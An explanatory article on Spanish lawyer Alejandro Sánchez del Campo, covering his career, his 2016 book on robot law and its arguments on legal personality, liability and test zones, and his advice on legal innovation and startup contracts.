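# Alejandro Sánchez del Campo, Spanish lawyer and writer on robot law

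## Who is Alejandro Sánchez del Campo, and how did he come to write about robots?

Alejandro Sánchez del Campo Redonet is a Spanish lawyer who worked for more than 20 years in the legal department of Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, and then joined the law firm Garrigues. In 2016 he published *Reflexiones de un replicante legal* ("Reflections of a Legal Replicant"), a 153-page book on the legal problems of robots and other new technologies. Replicants are the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

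The book belongs to robot law (*derecho de los robots*), the study of how legal rules apply to robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or how they should change in order to apply. The field was young when he wrote. Two years later, in *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho*, an analysis for the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid, Barrio Andrés (2018) still presented it as a new branch of law that had appeared because robots and AI were raising problems for lawyers, much as the internet had.

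### From Telefónica to Garrigues

Most of what is public about his career comes from one article in the legal magazine *Iberian Lawyer*, Vidal's *La mano derecha de las firmas* ("The firms' right hand"). In 2020, as Spain was coming out of its first COVID-19 lockdown, the magazine asked four senior lawyers what they were doing for their firms in the crisis. Vidal reported their answers and added a short profile of each.

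Sánchez del Campo was an in-house lawyer at Telefónica. He told Vidal that he had held various posts and responsibilities there, but the profile names only one, *gerente* (manager) in the legal department. It describes him doing a generalist's work, advising on all kinds of legal and business questions and negotiating with large Spanish and foreign companies, and doesn't mention robots as part of that work.

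At Garrigues he became of counsel, a title for a senior lawyer who is attached to a firm but is neither a partner nor an ordinary associate. The other three in the article had reached that position in different ways. Amelia Buergo had also worked in-house, at Banco Santander, Alfonso Suárez had joined his firm as a partner, and Vicente Moret was a lawyer for the Spanish parliament. Moret thought an of counsel should use experience from an earlier career to forecast where regulation is heading and where the firm might find new work.

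Sánchez del Campo said he coordinated and promoted the firm's advice to startups and its relations with companies' open innovation departments. Open innovation is a company's practice of taking ideas and products from outside, often from startups. He added that the pandemic had not changed his duties. He gave the same job title in *The keys to successful collaboration between startups and large companies*, an article he wrote for the firm during the pandemic, and credited the term "open innovation" to the professor Henry Chesbrough.

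The service he worked in draws on several of the firm's departments. According to Garrigues' *Startups & Open innovation* page, its lawyers:

- draft shareholders' agreements and the terms on which startups enter incubators and accelerators (programmes that support young companies)
- plan the protection of patents, trademarks, software and know-how
- advise on personal data and help clients through cyberattacks
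- handle the tax and employment questions of new companies.

The page does mention AI, but as a question of property. The firm suggests that clients ask how to protect an algorithm and who owns works made using AI. In August 2026 the page named one global head of the service, Carolina Pina. Sánchez del Campo's absence from the page is little evidence that he had left the firm, since an of counsel need not appear in a list of heads.

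He also told Vidal about Garrigues Digital, a working group that the firm set up in response to the digital economy. It forms small teams from across the firm and arranges them by industry, so that a client with a new business model meets lawyers who know that kind of business. In 2020 its "hubs" included:

- FinTech (financial technology)
- online platforms
- Industry 4.0 (automated and networked manufacturing)
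- CleanTech (environmental technology)
- esports
- MediaTech
- FashionTech.

Robots had no hub of their own. Industry 4.0 probably came closest.

### Teaching, the Madrid bar and the ENATIC award

As of 2020 he taught at the Centro de Estudios Garrigues, the firm's school, which offers master's degrees in business law. He also spoke regularly on postgraduate courses and at universities. Vidal's profile lists his subjects as intellectual property, audiovisual law, new technologies and innovation in legal services. The first two fit his membership of DENAE, the Spanish association for entertainment law.

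He was also a member of the Madrid bar, and in 2020 he co-chaired its section on firm management and innovation. In the spring of 2022 he taught technology on a 60-hour course about managing a professional firm. The dean of the Madrid bar and the president of Auren, a professional services firm, coordinated the course. He covered management tools, legal software, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Although he had written a book on robots, a different lecturer, Ricardo Oliva León, taught robotics, AI and blockchain.

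By 2023 he no longer co-chaired the section. Its chairs that year were José Ramón Moratalla, who worked in market analysis at the legal publisher Lefebvre, and Sara Molina, a digital transformation consultant at Deloitte Legal, according to the Madrid bar (ICAM, 2023).

The only prize in Vidal's profile of him is the 2016 award for best digital jurist from ENATIC, a Spanish association of specialists in information technology law. ITechLaw, an international association of technology lawyers, called ENATIC the leading body of its kind in Spain. That praise deserves somewhat less weight because ITechLaw was sponsoring ENATIC's congress at the time and was itself a candidate for one of the 2016 awards. ENATIC planned to present the awards at the congress in Madrid on 27 January, probably in 2017. His book also dates from 2016, but the profile does not mention it or give a reason for the award,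 so the two may be unrelated.

### His route to robot law

In 2020 Sánchez del Campo traced his interest in technology to Telefónica. He told Vidal that his years there had made him familiar with the technological side of law. He had also been familiar for years with legaltech (technology used to deliver or manage legal services) and innovation in the legal sector.

This explains his background but not how he came to write about robots. A lawyer at a telecommunications company has to deal with technology whether or not robots interest him, and none of the remarks that Vidal printed are about robots.

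Sánchez del Campo comes closer to giving a reason in his book. López Jiménez (2019), in *Recensión. Reflexiones de un replicante legal*, a review in the Mexican journal *Paakat*, quotes him as writing that the dizzying pace of new technology has brought a new paradigm, and that lawyers, like other economic and social actors, "cannot (must not)" stand apart from what is happening. Nieto Mengotti, who wrote the preface, put the professional attraction more bluntly, saying that where there is disruption there is law, and that conflict is a lawyer's natural trade.

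Both are reasons for lawyers in general to take an interest in new technology, but they do not explain why Sánchez del Campo put robots first. They would apply equally well to a book about the internet or digital currencies, and the subtitle of his book also mentions "disruptive technologies" alongside robotics.

The available sources contain no record of a law degree, no account of when or why he first turned to robots, and no trace of his work after 2022. They also lack start and end dates for his posts at Telefónica and Garrigues, so it is uncertain which of the two employed him when he wrote the book. He had left Telefónica by 2020 after more than 20 years there, so he must have joined by 2000 and had at least fifteen years of the company's legal work behind him when the book appeared in 2016. Most of the experience he credited in 2020 therefore came before the book.

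## What does his book say about robots and the law?

Sánchez del Campo wrote the book, published by Thomson Reuters Aranzadi, for lawyers and others whose work was changing because of technology. Its 15 chapters start with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and end with the legal consequences of time travel. In between, he covers robots as workers, companions, weapons and lovers, and subjects that have little to do with robots, such as 3D printing, bitcoin and the efforts of some very rich businessmen to end death. The tone is often light. In the last chapter, he uses the film *Back to the Future Part II* to consider what would happen to patents, designs and image rights if someone carried them back from the future. López Jiménez found the writing simple and the treatment rigorous.

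His review is the fullest public account of the book's arguments, but it needs careful reading because he often shifts from reporting the book to giving his own opinion without saying so. He attributes the views on test zones, robot marriage and expert forums to the author by name or title.

In many chapters Sánchez del Campo seems to have collected striking cases and left the legal question open. In one case, an NGO placed Sweetie, a computer-generated girl, on internet forums to attract sexual predators. About 1,000 people of 70 nationalities tried to contact her, and an Australian court convicted one of them. The chapter on work describes Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and raises the question of whether a "virtual boss" that runs on algorithms may hire, assess and dismiss people. In the part on driverless cars, a car is about to hit a school bus, and its software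 must either sacrifice the car's lone driver or endanger the children. López Jiménez reports no answers to the legal questions in these cases.

### Legal personality, rights and marriage

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. People and companies have it, but robots do not. Sánchez del Campo discusses legal personality in his second chapter, along with the idea of giving rights to robots, which he compares with the laws against mistreating animals. López Jiménez mentions Sánchez del Campo's comparison but does not say what he concluded from it.

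How useful the comparison is depends on why the law protects animals. If the law protects them because they suffer, that reason doesn't apply to a robot that feels nothing. But a law against cruelty can also be based on how cruelty affects the people who commit or see it, and that reason could extend to robots.

Barrio Andrés (2024) develops this second line in *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots*. Citing the researcher Kate Darling, he notes that people tend to relate to robots much as they do to animals, and that many see harming a humanoid robot as wrong. He suggests that some countries might therefore ban the "abuse" of robots, and that if people had a duty not to harm a robot, the robot would have a matching right not to be harmed.

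That last step is doubtful. People already have a duty not to smash a bus shelter, but they owe it to the shelter's owner or to the public, and nobody concludes that the shelter has rights. A ban on abusing robots could work the same way.

Still, the law can give personality to things that feel nothing. Companies are the usual example, and in 2022 Spain recognised the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in Murcia, as a legal person. Barrio Andrés argues that nobody believes a company is alive, yet the law treats it as a person so that it can trade in its own name and its shareholders' losses are limited. He thinks treating a robot as a person might be useful in similar ways, although he considers it a remote possibility for now. He says existing law generally treats robots of every kind as movable property. The one significant exception he gives is Saudi Arabia, which granted citizenship to a humanoid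 robot, Sophia, in 2017.

The European Parliament took up the idea the year after Sánchez del Campo's book. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a status of "electronic person" for robots. According to the programme of a Madrid robotics congress organised by Fide (2017), the status would go to certain intelligent and autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. In 2018, Barrio Andrés listed the Parliament's other proposals, which included a European robotics agency, a register of intelligent robots, a voluntary code of ethics and rules on liability.

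The proposal therefore had more to do with compensation than with any belief that robots deserved rights. Méndez Serrano (2024), in *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*, also traces the push for legal personality for robots to the need to hold them liable. But a robot owns nothing, so someone would have to put money into a fund or buy insurance before a victim could collect, and the law could simply make that person liable instead.

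Electronic personality did not become EU law. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said, in a resolution on AI liability, that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, places duties on the companies and other bodies that supply or use AI systems and does not make the systems legal persons.

Sánchez del Campo disagreed with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, who had argued that the law should allow marriage between humans and robots because people have the right to choose whom they marry. Sánchez del Campo replied that this was taking things to extremes. Given robots' autonomy and ability to learn at the time and, above all, their lack of consciousness, he saw no sense in thinking about marital or sexual rights of any kind.

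Marchant argues from the human's freedom, while Sánchez del Campo argues from what the robot lacks. Consent connects the two arguments, though López Jiménez does not report that either man mentioned it. Marriage requires both parties to agree, so one person's freedom to choose is not enough if a robot cannot agree to anything. Read this way, Sánchez del Campo's reply is a good one, but it is narrower than it may seem. It would not rule out treating a robot as a legal person in order to pay for accidents, since companies are legal persons without being conscious. It also applies only to robots as they were when he wrote.

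### Test zones and the cost of an accident

The same chapter deals with liability for the harm that robots cause. López Jiménez calls the discussion detailed but reports only one proposal from it, the *zona franca*, or test zone. Developers can try robots there in fully real conditions without breaking the law or asking the local authorities for special permits. Sánchez del Campo took the idea from Erica Palmerini, an Italian legal scholar, and pointed to Japan and South Korea as examples.

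The proposal would appeal to developers. A laboratory has no dogs, prams or delivery vans parked across the pavement, so developers have to test a robot outside to learn how it copes with them. They will learn slowly if each test needs an exceptional permit. But the proposal is an odd fit for a discussion of liability, because permits and compensation claims are separate matters.

Suppose a company tests a delivery robot on a Spanish city street. The robot turns without warning, knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist.

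Outside a test zone, the first question might be whether the company had a permit to run the robot on the street. If it didn't, the authorities could stop the trial and perhaps fine the company. Inside a zone, the trial is lawful without a special permit, but the proposal, as López Jiménez describes it, has no rule on who must compensate the pedestrian for her broken wrist.

Going by Barrio Andrés's 2024 article, she would have to find a person or company behind the robot, because the robot is not a legal person and cannot be liable. Perhaps the company sent it out on a route that was too crowded, the manufacturer failed to foresee an ordinary situation when designing it, or an employee supervised it badly. When none of these is clear, Barrio Andrés thinks the law may have to presume fault or causation, or make someone liable without fault.

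He also warns against blaming the supervisor too readily. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they had no real chance of controlling. If the employee in the example was watching twenty robots on a screen and had half a second to react, the fault probably lies with whoever arranged the work that way.

EU law now answers part of the question. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If the robot was defective, the pedestrian can claim from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. She must normally prove the defect and its link to her injury, but a court can presume either one if the technology makes it excessively difficult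 to prove and she shows that it is likely.

A manufacturer might avoid liability under the directive by arguing that a prototype on trial had not yet reached the market or entered service. And if the robot worked properly but the company used it carelessly, she would have to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. According to Barrio Andrés, the AI Act classes the most intelligent robots as high-risk systems but contains no specific rules on civil liability.

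The AI Act does contain something like a test zone, called a regulatory sandbox. A national authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system, sometimes in real conditions, for a limited time before putting it on the market. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any harm the tests cause to other people. In the illustration, the company could therefore avoid a fine and still owe the pedestrian damages.

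A sandbox only partly resembles his proposal. Sánchez del Campo proposes a physical zone where special permits would not be needed. A sandbox is a supervised programme for a particular AI system, and joining one does not in itself give a robot permission to use a public street.

Spain's own sandbox was even further from Sánchez del Campo's idea of a place to test robots under fewer rules. Royal Decree 817/2023 created it as a temporary scheme, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, mainly to try out the requirements then planned for high-risk systems by having companies practise meeting them.

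There is no evidence that his book influenced the directive, the AI Act or the Spanish decree. Their similarities to his proposal are at least as likely to come from an older common source, since he took the idea of test zones from Palmerini and from countries that already had them.

### Autonomous weapons and the making of new law

The book's eighth chapter covers autonomous weapons. A UN group discussed their technical, ethical, legal and operational aspects in 2015 without reaching firm conclusions. In López Jiménez's account, the central question is how to regulate such weapons, not whether to ban or allow them, because they already exist. Here, as in some other passages, he does not make clear whether he is reporting Sánchez del Campo's view or giving his own.

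The reason is weak, whoever held it, because states have banned weapons that were already in wide use. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, for example, prohibits anti-personnel mines for the countries that joined it. Lawmakers cannot ignore a weapon that exists, but they can still choose to ban it. A better case for regulation would have to show that a ban could not work, perhaps because countries could not agree on which weapons it covered or check whether others were obeying it. López Jiménez reports no argument of that kind.

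Sánchez del Campo's advice to lawmakers relies on RoboLaw, an EU project on the legal and ethical questions that robots raise. The project gave European and national regulators guidance and principles, and its report covered driverless cars, robot surgeons and technology that enhances the human body. Palmerini worked on RoboLaw, so Sánchez del Campo's test zones and his advice to legislators probably draw heavily on the work of the same group of researchers.

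In López Jiménez's summary, the problem behind both is that technology is always ahead of the law. When the first Fords appeared on American roads, no legislator could have imagined that cars would one day drive themselves. Barrio Andrés concluded in 2018 that governments should regulate early, while they can still affect how companies design the technology. Test zones fit a more gradual approach, in which developers put robots on a few streets and legislators learn from what happens. Governments can combine the two approaches, but each begins with a different step.

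Sánchez del Campo also called for more open forums where experts could offer views and suggestions for legislators to consider. He later helped run a similar event, as academic director of the second Robotiuris congress on the legal and ethical aspects of robots and AI, on 16 November 2017. Fide, a Madrid foundation that brings lawyers and other professionals together for debate, had held the first in 2016, the year his book came out.

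The range of speakers matched what he had asked for. Besides many lawyers, Fide invited the philosopher José Antonio Marina, a neurorehabilitation researcher and Ramón López de Mántaras, who had founded a Spanish public institute for AI research. Several sessions covered topics from the book, including cyborgs, robots at work and autonomous weapons. Sánchez del Campo spoke about connected toys and home assistants.

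It was less open than the forums he had described. A place cost €690, although Fide's members paid half and two professional associations got a 25% discount. The programme listed nobody as representing a legislature and did not explain how the experts' suggestions would reach one. An unsigned introduction called for a deep national debate that would include medicine, engineering, science and business. This is close to Sánchez del Campo's own view, but he may not have written the introduction.

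### Reception and place among Spanish books

López Jiménez wrote that the book captivates the reader from the start and called its treatment of most subjects masterly. But most of his review describes the book chapter by chapter, and he does not dispute any of its arguments or compare it with other books in the field. His praise is good evidence that the book is readable but weaker evidence that its arguments are sound. No second review has been found.

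Barrio Andrés's 2018 analysis for the Elcano Royal Institute cites Rafael de Asís's *Una mirada a la robótica desde los derechos humanos* ("A look at robotics from the standpoint of human rights") but not Sánchez del Campo. Little can be concluded from this omission, because the analysis has only ten notes and several of them refer to Barrio Andrés's own publications.

Caballero Trenado (2019), in *Reseña*, called another book, *Derecho de los Robots* (Barrio Andrés, 2018), the first monograph of its kind written in Spanish, a claim relevant to Sánchez del Campo's place in the field. The book contains ten chapters by different specialists, and its first edition came out in March 2018.

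That is hard to accept literally. A monograph is a detailed study of one subject, usually by one author, and this was a collection. De Asís had also already published a book on robotics and human rights, which Barrio Andrés dates to 2015 and other references to 2014. Sánchez del Campo's book, with "the legal challenges of robotics" in its subtitle, followed in 2016, so it was not the first Spanish book on robots and the law either.

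The claim makes more sense if "of its kind" means a systematic treatment of robot law, one branch of law at a time. The 2018 collection has separate chapters on civil liability, criminal law, employment and tax, and goes into more legal detail than Sánchez del Campo seems to have done. Juan Gómez-Riesco argues that since robots are unlikely to gain legal personality soon, victims should get compensation through an existing liability system. His chapter favours liability without fault in some cases, according to *La robótica y el derecho* (2018), a summary in the insurance magazine Consorseguros. Elena Domínguez wants civil and administrative legislation first, followed by as few changes to the criminal code as possible.

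Sánchez del Campo had written about personality, liability, crime and work two years earlier, but for a broader readership and alongside bitcoin and time travel. His book is one of the early Spanish works on robots and the law, and it introduces the subject to people who had not yet thought about it. A shorter collection edited by Carlos Rogel Vide, *Los robots y el Derecho*, also came out in 2018. López Jiménez (2021) also reviewed that collection, in *Recensión a Rogel Vide, Carlos (Coord.): Los Robots y el Derecho*.

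## What does he tell lawyers and companies about technology?

In the thirteenth chapter of his book, Sánchez del Campo turns from robots to lawyers. He thought it more than likely that the legal sector would change more in the next two decades than in the last two centuries. López Jiménez, who reports the prediction, adds that the disruption was coming mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom. The prediction may have come from the British writer Richard Susskind, who had made almost the same one in *Tomorrow's Lawyers* in 2013. López Jiménez does not mention Susskind, so it is unclear whether Sánchez del Campo credited him.

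López Jiménez writes that lawyers should get out of the legal world more and meet physicists, engineers, doctors, philosophers and economists. They should also leave their comfort zone, be more creative, and work on their personal brand and online reputation. López Jiménez does not explicitly attribute this advice to Sánchez del Campo, but it is probably his. It fits the mix of speakers at the robotics congress he directed in 2017.

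Meeting engineers is more useful to lawyers than building a personal brand, which may bring in clients but doesn't improve the advice they get. A lawyer who defends the maker of a delivery robot after an accident needs to know what the robot's sensors recorded and how long it keeps the data, and an engineer can explain that in five minutes.

By 2020 his case for change had become more commercial. He told Vidal that it was time for firms to commit firmly to innovation in their processes, communication, culture and how they provide their service, as well as in technology. Clients were increasingly demanding and the sector was very competitive, he said, so a firm that wanted to keep or improve its position had no other option in the short and medium term.

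Much of this goes beyond buying legaltech. A firm can buy software that reviews contracts and still send its client a long memo a week late. Sánchez del Campo seems to mean that firms have to change their service as well as their technology, although Vidal printed no example from him of a process that needed changing.

He also said that innovation had been central to Garrigues since its founding almost 80 years earlier, and that a high percentage of its partners and lawyers were eager to try new methods and tools. He was speaking about his employer in a trade magazine, so this is weak evidence of how the firm worked.

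### The prediction ten years on

His prediction is hard to test. López Jiménez reports no measure of change, and the two centuries include both the Civil Code of 1889 and the first woman to join a Spanish bar association, in 1922. The two decades don't end until 2036, but halfway through there is some evidence on what tools lawyers use and how their firms are organised.

On 10 April 2026 Spain's national bar council, the Consejo General de la Abogacía Española (2026), told lawyers in its *Circular interpretativa del Código Deontológico de la Abogacía Española número 3/2026* that they may use generative AI (systems that produce text and other content) to draft legal documents. They must check the result, and filing or delivering a document that contains AI errors can be a serious disciplinary offence. The council said it concentrated on such documents because of their "proliferation". It published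 no count, so the circular is good evidence that the problem exists but doesn't show how many lawyers use AI.

Over 90% of legal professionals use at least one AI tool every day, according to an international Wolters Kluwer survey described in Gibson's *Legal experts discuss scaling AI in first webinar* (2026). But Foqum's *Legal AI View 2026* (2026) gives Spanish law firms only 2.5 out of 10 for AI adoption, compared with 4 for companies' legal departments and 7 for legal publishers.

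Both could be right, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts as a daily user even if the rest of the firm works as it did in 2016. Neither source is neutral, since Wolters Kluwer sells software to lawyers and Foqum is an AI consultancy. Foqum's scores are also expert opinion rather than survey results, and Gibson's figure isn't specific to Spain.

Foqum's scores lend some support to what Sánchez del Campo said about demanding clients. If companies' legal departments are ahead of law firms, they may ask why an outside lawyer needs three days for a task that their software does in an hour. KPMG, which sells legal services to these departments, advises their heads in *Reinventar la función legal* (2026) to treat outside suppliers as an extension of the in-house team, which could make such questions more common.

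Foqum also describes a wide gap between large law firms and small ones, which are still exploring AI. Most Spanish firms are tiny. In 2023 lawyers working alone made up 70% of the businesses in the sector, according to the Consejo General de la Abogacía Española's *La abogacía supera holgadamente la crisis pandémica* (2025). Only 19 firms had more than 250 people, and together they employed about 7% of the sector's workforce. The enthusiasm that Sánchez del Campo saw at Garrigues, one of the country's largest firms, is therefore weak evidence about the typical Spanish lawyer.

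The same figures, which cover 2018 to 2023, point to slow change in how the profession is organised:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers working alone (businesses) | 68,203 | 61,569 |
| Firms of 10 to 19 people | 1,135 | 2,289 |
| People working in the sector | 171,584 | 168,051 |
| Share of billing by firms of fewer than 20 people | 70.5% | 66.6% |

Total billing rose by about 30% while the number of people fell slightly. The council attributes this mainly to higher productivity, but it does not say that it adjusted the figures for inflation, so higher prices may explain part of the rise. The number of firms with 10 to 19 people doubled, which is a real change, but small firms kept two thirds of the business. These figures don't seem to show more change than in two centuries.

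The figures stop in 2023, when generative AI had only just reached most offices, and they do not measure its use. The council expects technology to keep pushing down the number of people in the sector. If the number falls quickly, Sánchez del Campo could still turn out to be right by 2036. So far, lawyers have changed their tools much faster than they have reorganised their firms.

His view of generative AI is unknown, as a search found no talk, course or article after 2020 in which he discusses AI. The Madrid bar, whose innovation section he had co-chaired, published a guide in October 2025 telling lawyers to use AI as support and never as a substitute for their professional judgement (de las Casas, 2025, *El ICAM lanza una guía de IA para abogados*). Garrigues has had other lawyers speak about AI. The programme of its forum on 19 November 2025, *Implicaciones legales de la innovación en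 la era de la IA* (2025), lists the intellectual property partners Carolina Pina and Cristina Mesa, and Begoña González, of counsel in the same field.

### Why startups and large companies fail to work together

His most practical advice is for companies and concerns open innovation. It comes from the 2020 article on startups that he wrote for Garrigues. In open innovation, knowledge can flow out of a company as well as in, according to *Innovación abierta y ecosistemas de innovación* (2024), a guide from Innobasque, the Basque innovation agency. The exchange has to be deliberate, so two companies that merely work together are not practising open innovation.

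Sánchez del Campo wrote that, in theory, startups and large companies both gain from working together. The startup gets money, customers to test its product on, a distribution network and advice from experienced executives. The large company gets ideas that may solve its technical and business problems. But he opened with a remark from a 2019 technology festival in Copenhagen that innovation departments "are where startups go to die". He thought the remark was a little exaggerated but reflected a real difficulty.

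He blamed the departments first. Some have no budget, strategy or leadership, and their projects seem meant for marketing, which he called "innovation theatre". Others cannot connect a startup with the part of the company that would use its product, or are in companies that decide too slowly and with too little openness.

Startups and large companies also clash over culture, and he did not blame only the large companies. Startups tend to see them as slow, hierarchical and bureaucratic. In his view, startups fail to understand why a company that operates on a large scale, or in a regulated market, needs internal procedures and a reliable product. A telephone company with millions of customers, for example, can't install a device that works only most of the time.

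Startups and larger companies also treat risk differently. A startup accepts that it will succeed only by taking many risks. As a company grows, its people tend to avoid decisions that could endanger the company or their own jobs. The concern about jobs makes sense, because a manager who approves a startup's product may get little credit if it works and a good deal of blame if it fails. Refusing is therefore safer for the manager, even when the product would probably help the company.

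He offered no figures on how often such collaborations fail. His evidence is the remark from Copenhagen, a webinar at the business school Esade and, presumably, his own experience. His employer, Garrigues, also had a commercial interest in the subject. The article appeared on the firm's website and recommends careful contracts, a service the firm sells, and Garrigues advertises that it has designed collaboration models for startups, accelerators and venture capital funds. That does not make the advice wrong, and some of it is unwelcome to the large companies that the firm would like as clients.

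### A contract in stages

Sánchez del Campo recommended that the two sides first spend time learning about each other's culture and needs, and then commit a step at a time. They begin with a memorandum of understanding, a short agreement that lets them start work with some guarantees. They then run one or more pilots to test whether the product works and makes commercial sense. They wait until after the pilots to sign a final contract that sets out their rights and obligations in detail.

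He wanted that final contract to contain:

- conditions precedent (things that must happen before an obligation takes effect)
- termination clauses, which set out when a party may leave
- a way to review the terms that made the parties sign, if the deal becomes clearly unbalanced
- quick methods for settling disputes.

Going in stages lets each side learn something before it risks more. But the large company can stop after any stage at little cost, while a startup may have spent half a year's money on the pilot. Sánchez del Campo did not discuss who should pay for a pilot or who should own the resulting improvements, which may be the two most important questions in the memorandum for a small firm.

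He also warned large companies that restrictive terms in their accelerators' standard contracts drive away the startups with the most potential. These contracts sometimes contain exclusivity clauses, which stop the startup from working with competitors, or preferential sale clauses. He did not define the latter, but they presumably give the large company first claim on the startup's shares or product.

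The reasoning is sound, because a promising startup has other offers and can refuse, which leaves the company with startups that have none. First claim on the shares can also lower their price, because other buyers will hesitate to spend months valuing a business that someone else can take at the last minute. A company that pays for a trial has a fair reason to want something in return, but a short period of exclusivity may be enough.

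His other example, the material adverse change clause, is less convincing. It lets a company that has agreed to buy another withdraw if something seriously harms the target business before the sale is completed. Sánchez del Campo recommended clauses of this kind because COVID-19 had shown how suddenly events can upset the balance of a contract. Spanish courts can sometimes adjust a contract after an unforeseeable change, but do so cautiously, so it makes sense for the parties to write their own rule.

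But this clause lets the buyer leave and puts the loss on the seller, usually the startup's founders in these deals, so it does not restore the balance. The review clause in his list is closer to his stated aim of distributing risk adequately.

### An illustration: a robot in the telephone exchange

In an invented example, a robotics firm with 12 employees makes a small wheeled robot that patrols telephone exchanges at night, looking for overheating equipment. The firm offers it to a large telephone company. The innovation department is keen, but the managers who run the exchanges control the budget and have never heard of the robot.

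The two companies sign a memorandum of understanding. It puts a manager from the exchanges in charge, requires both sides to keep what they learn confidential, and commits the telephone company to paying €20,000 for a trial. Neither side has to sign anything further.

The pilot lasts three months in three exchanges in one city. The robot has to detect nine out of ten faults that engineers set up, and it must cost less than sending a technician. If the pilot fails, the telephone company loses €20,000 but avoids equipping all its exchanges with robots that don't work.

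The robot passes, and the final contract provides for 10,000 inspections a year at €50 each, or €500,000. As a condition precedent, the robotics firm must insure against damage to the equipment. The telephone company may terminate the contract if the robot cuts off customers twice in a year. If the sides disagree about whether the robot missed a fault, an independent engineer decides within 15 days.

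The review clause matters most to the robotics firm, which is the smaller company. Suppose the service costs it €300,000 a year to run, however many inspections it carries out. The telephone company then closes half its exchanges, and inspections fall to 5,000. The robotics firm now takes in €250,000 a year and loses €50,000. The review clause lets it ask for a new price before it runs out of money.

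The telephone company's standard contract also bars the firm from selling the robot to any other telephone company for five years. Spain has only a few large operators, so the firm would give up most of its home market for one customer. The firm offers six months instead. If the telephone company insists on five years, a firm with other offers will probably turn down the deal.

Two years later the telephone company agrees to buy the robotics firm. They sign in March and plan to close in June. In May several of the robots catch fire, and most of the firm's other customers cancel their orders. If the contract has a material adverse change clause, the telephone company could probably withdraw, leaving the founders with a damaged business and no buyer. Before signing, the founders should have asked for a precise definition of a serious change, such as the loss of 40% of annual revenue.
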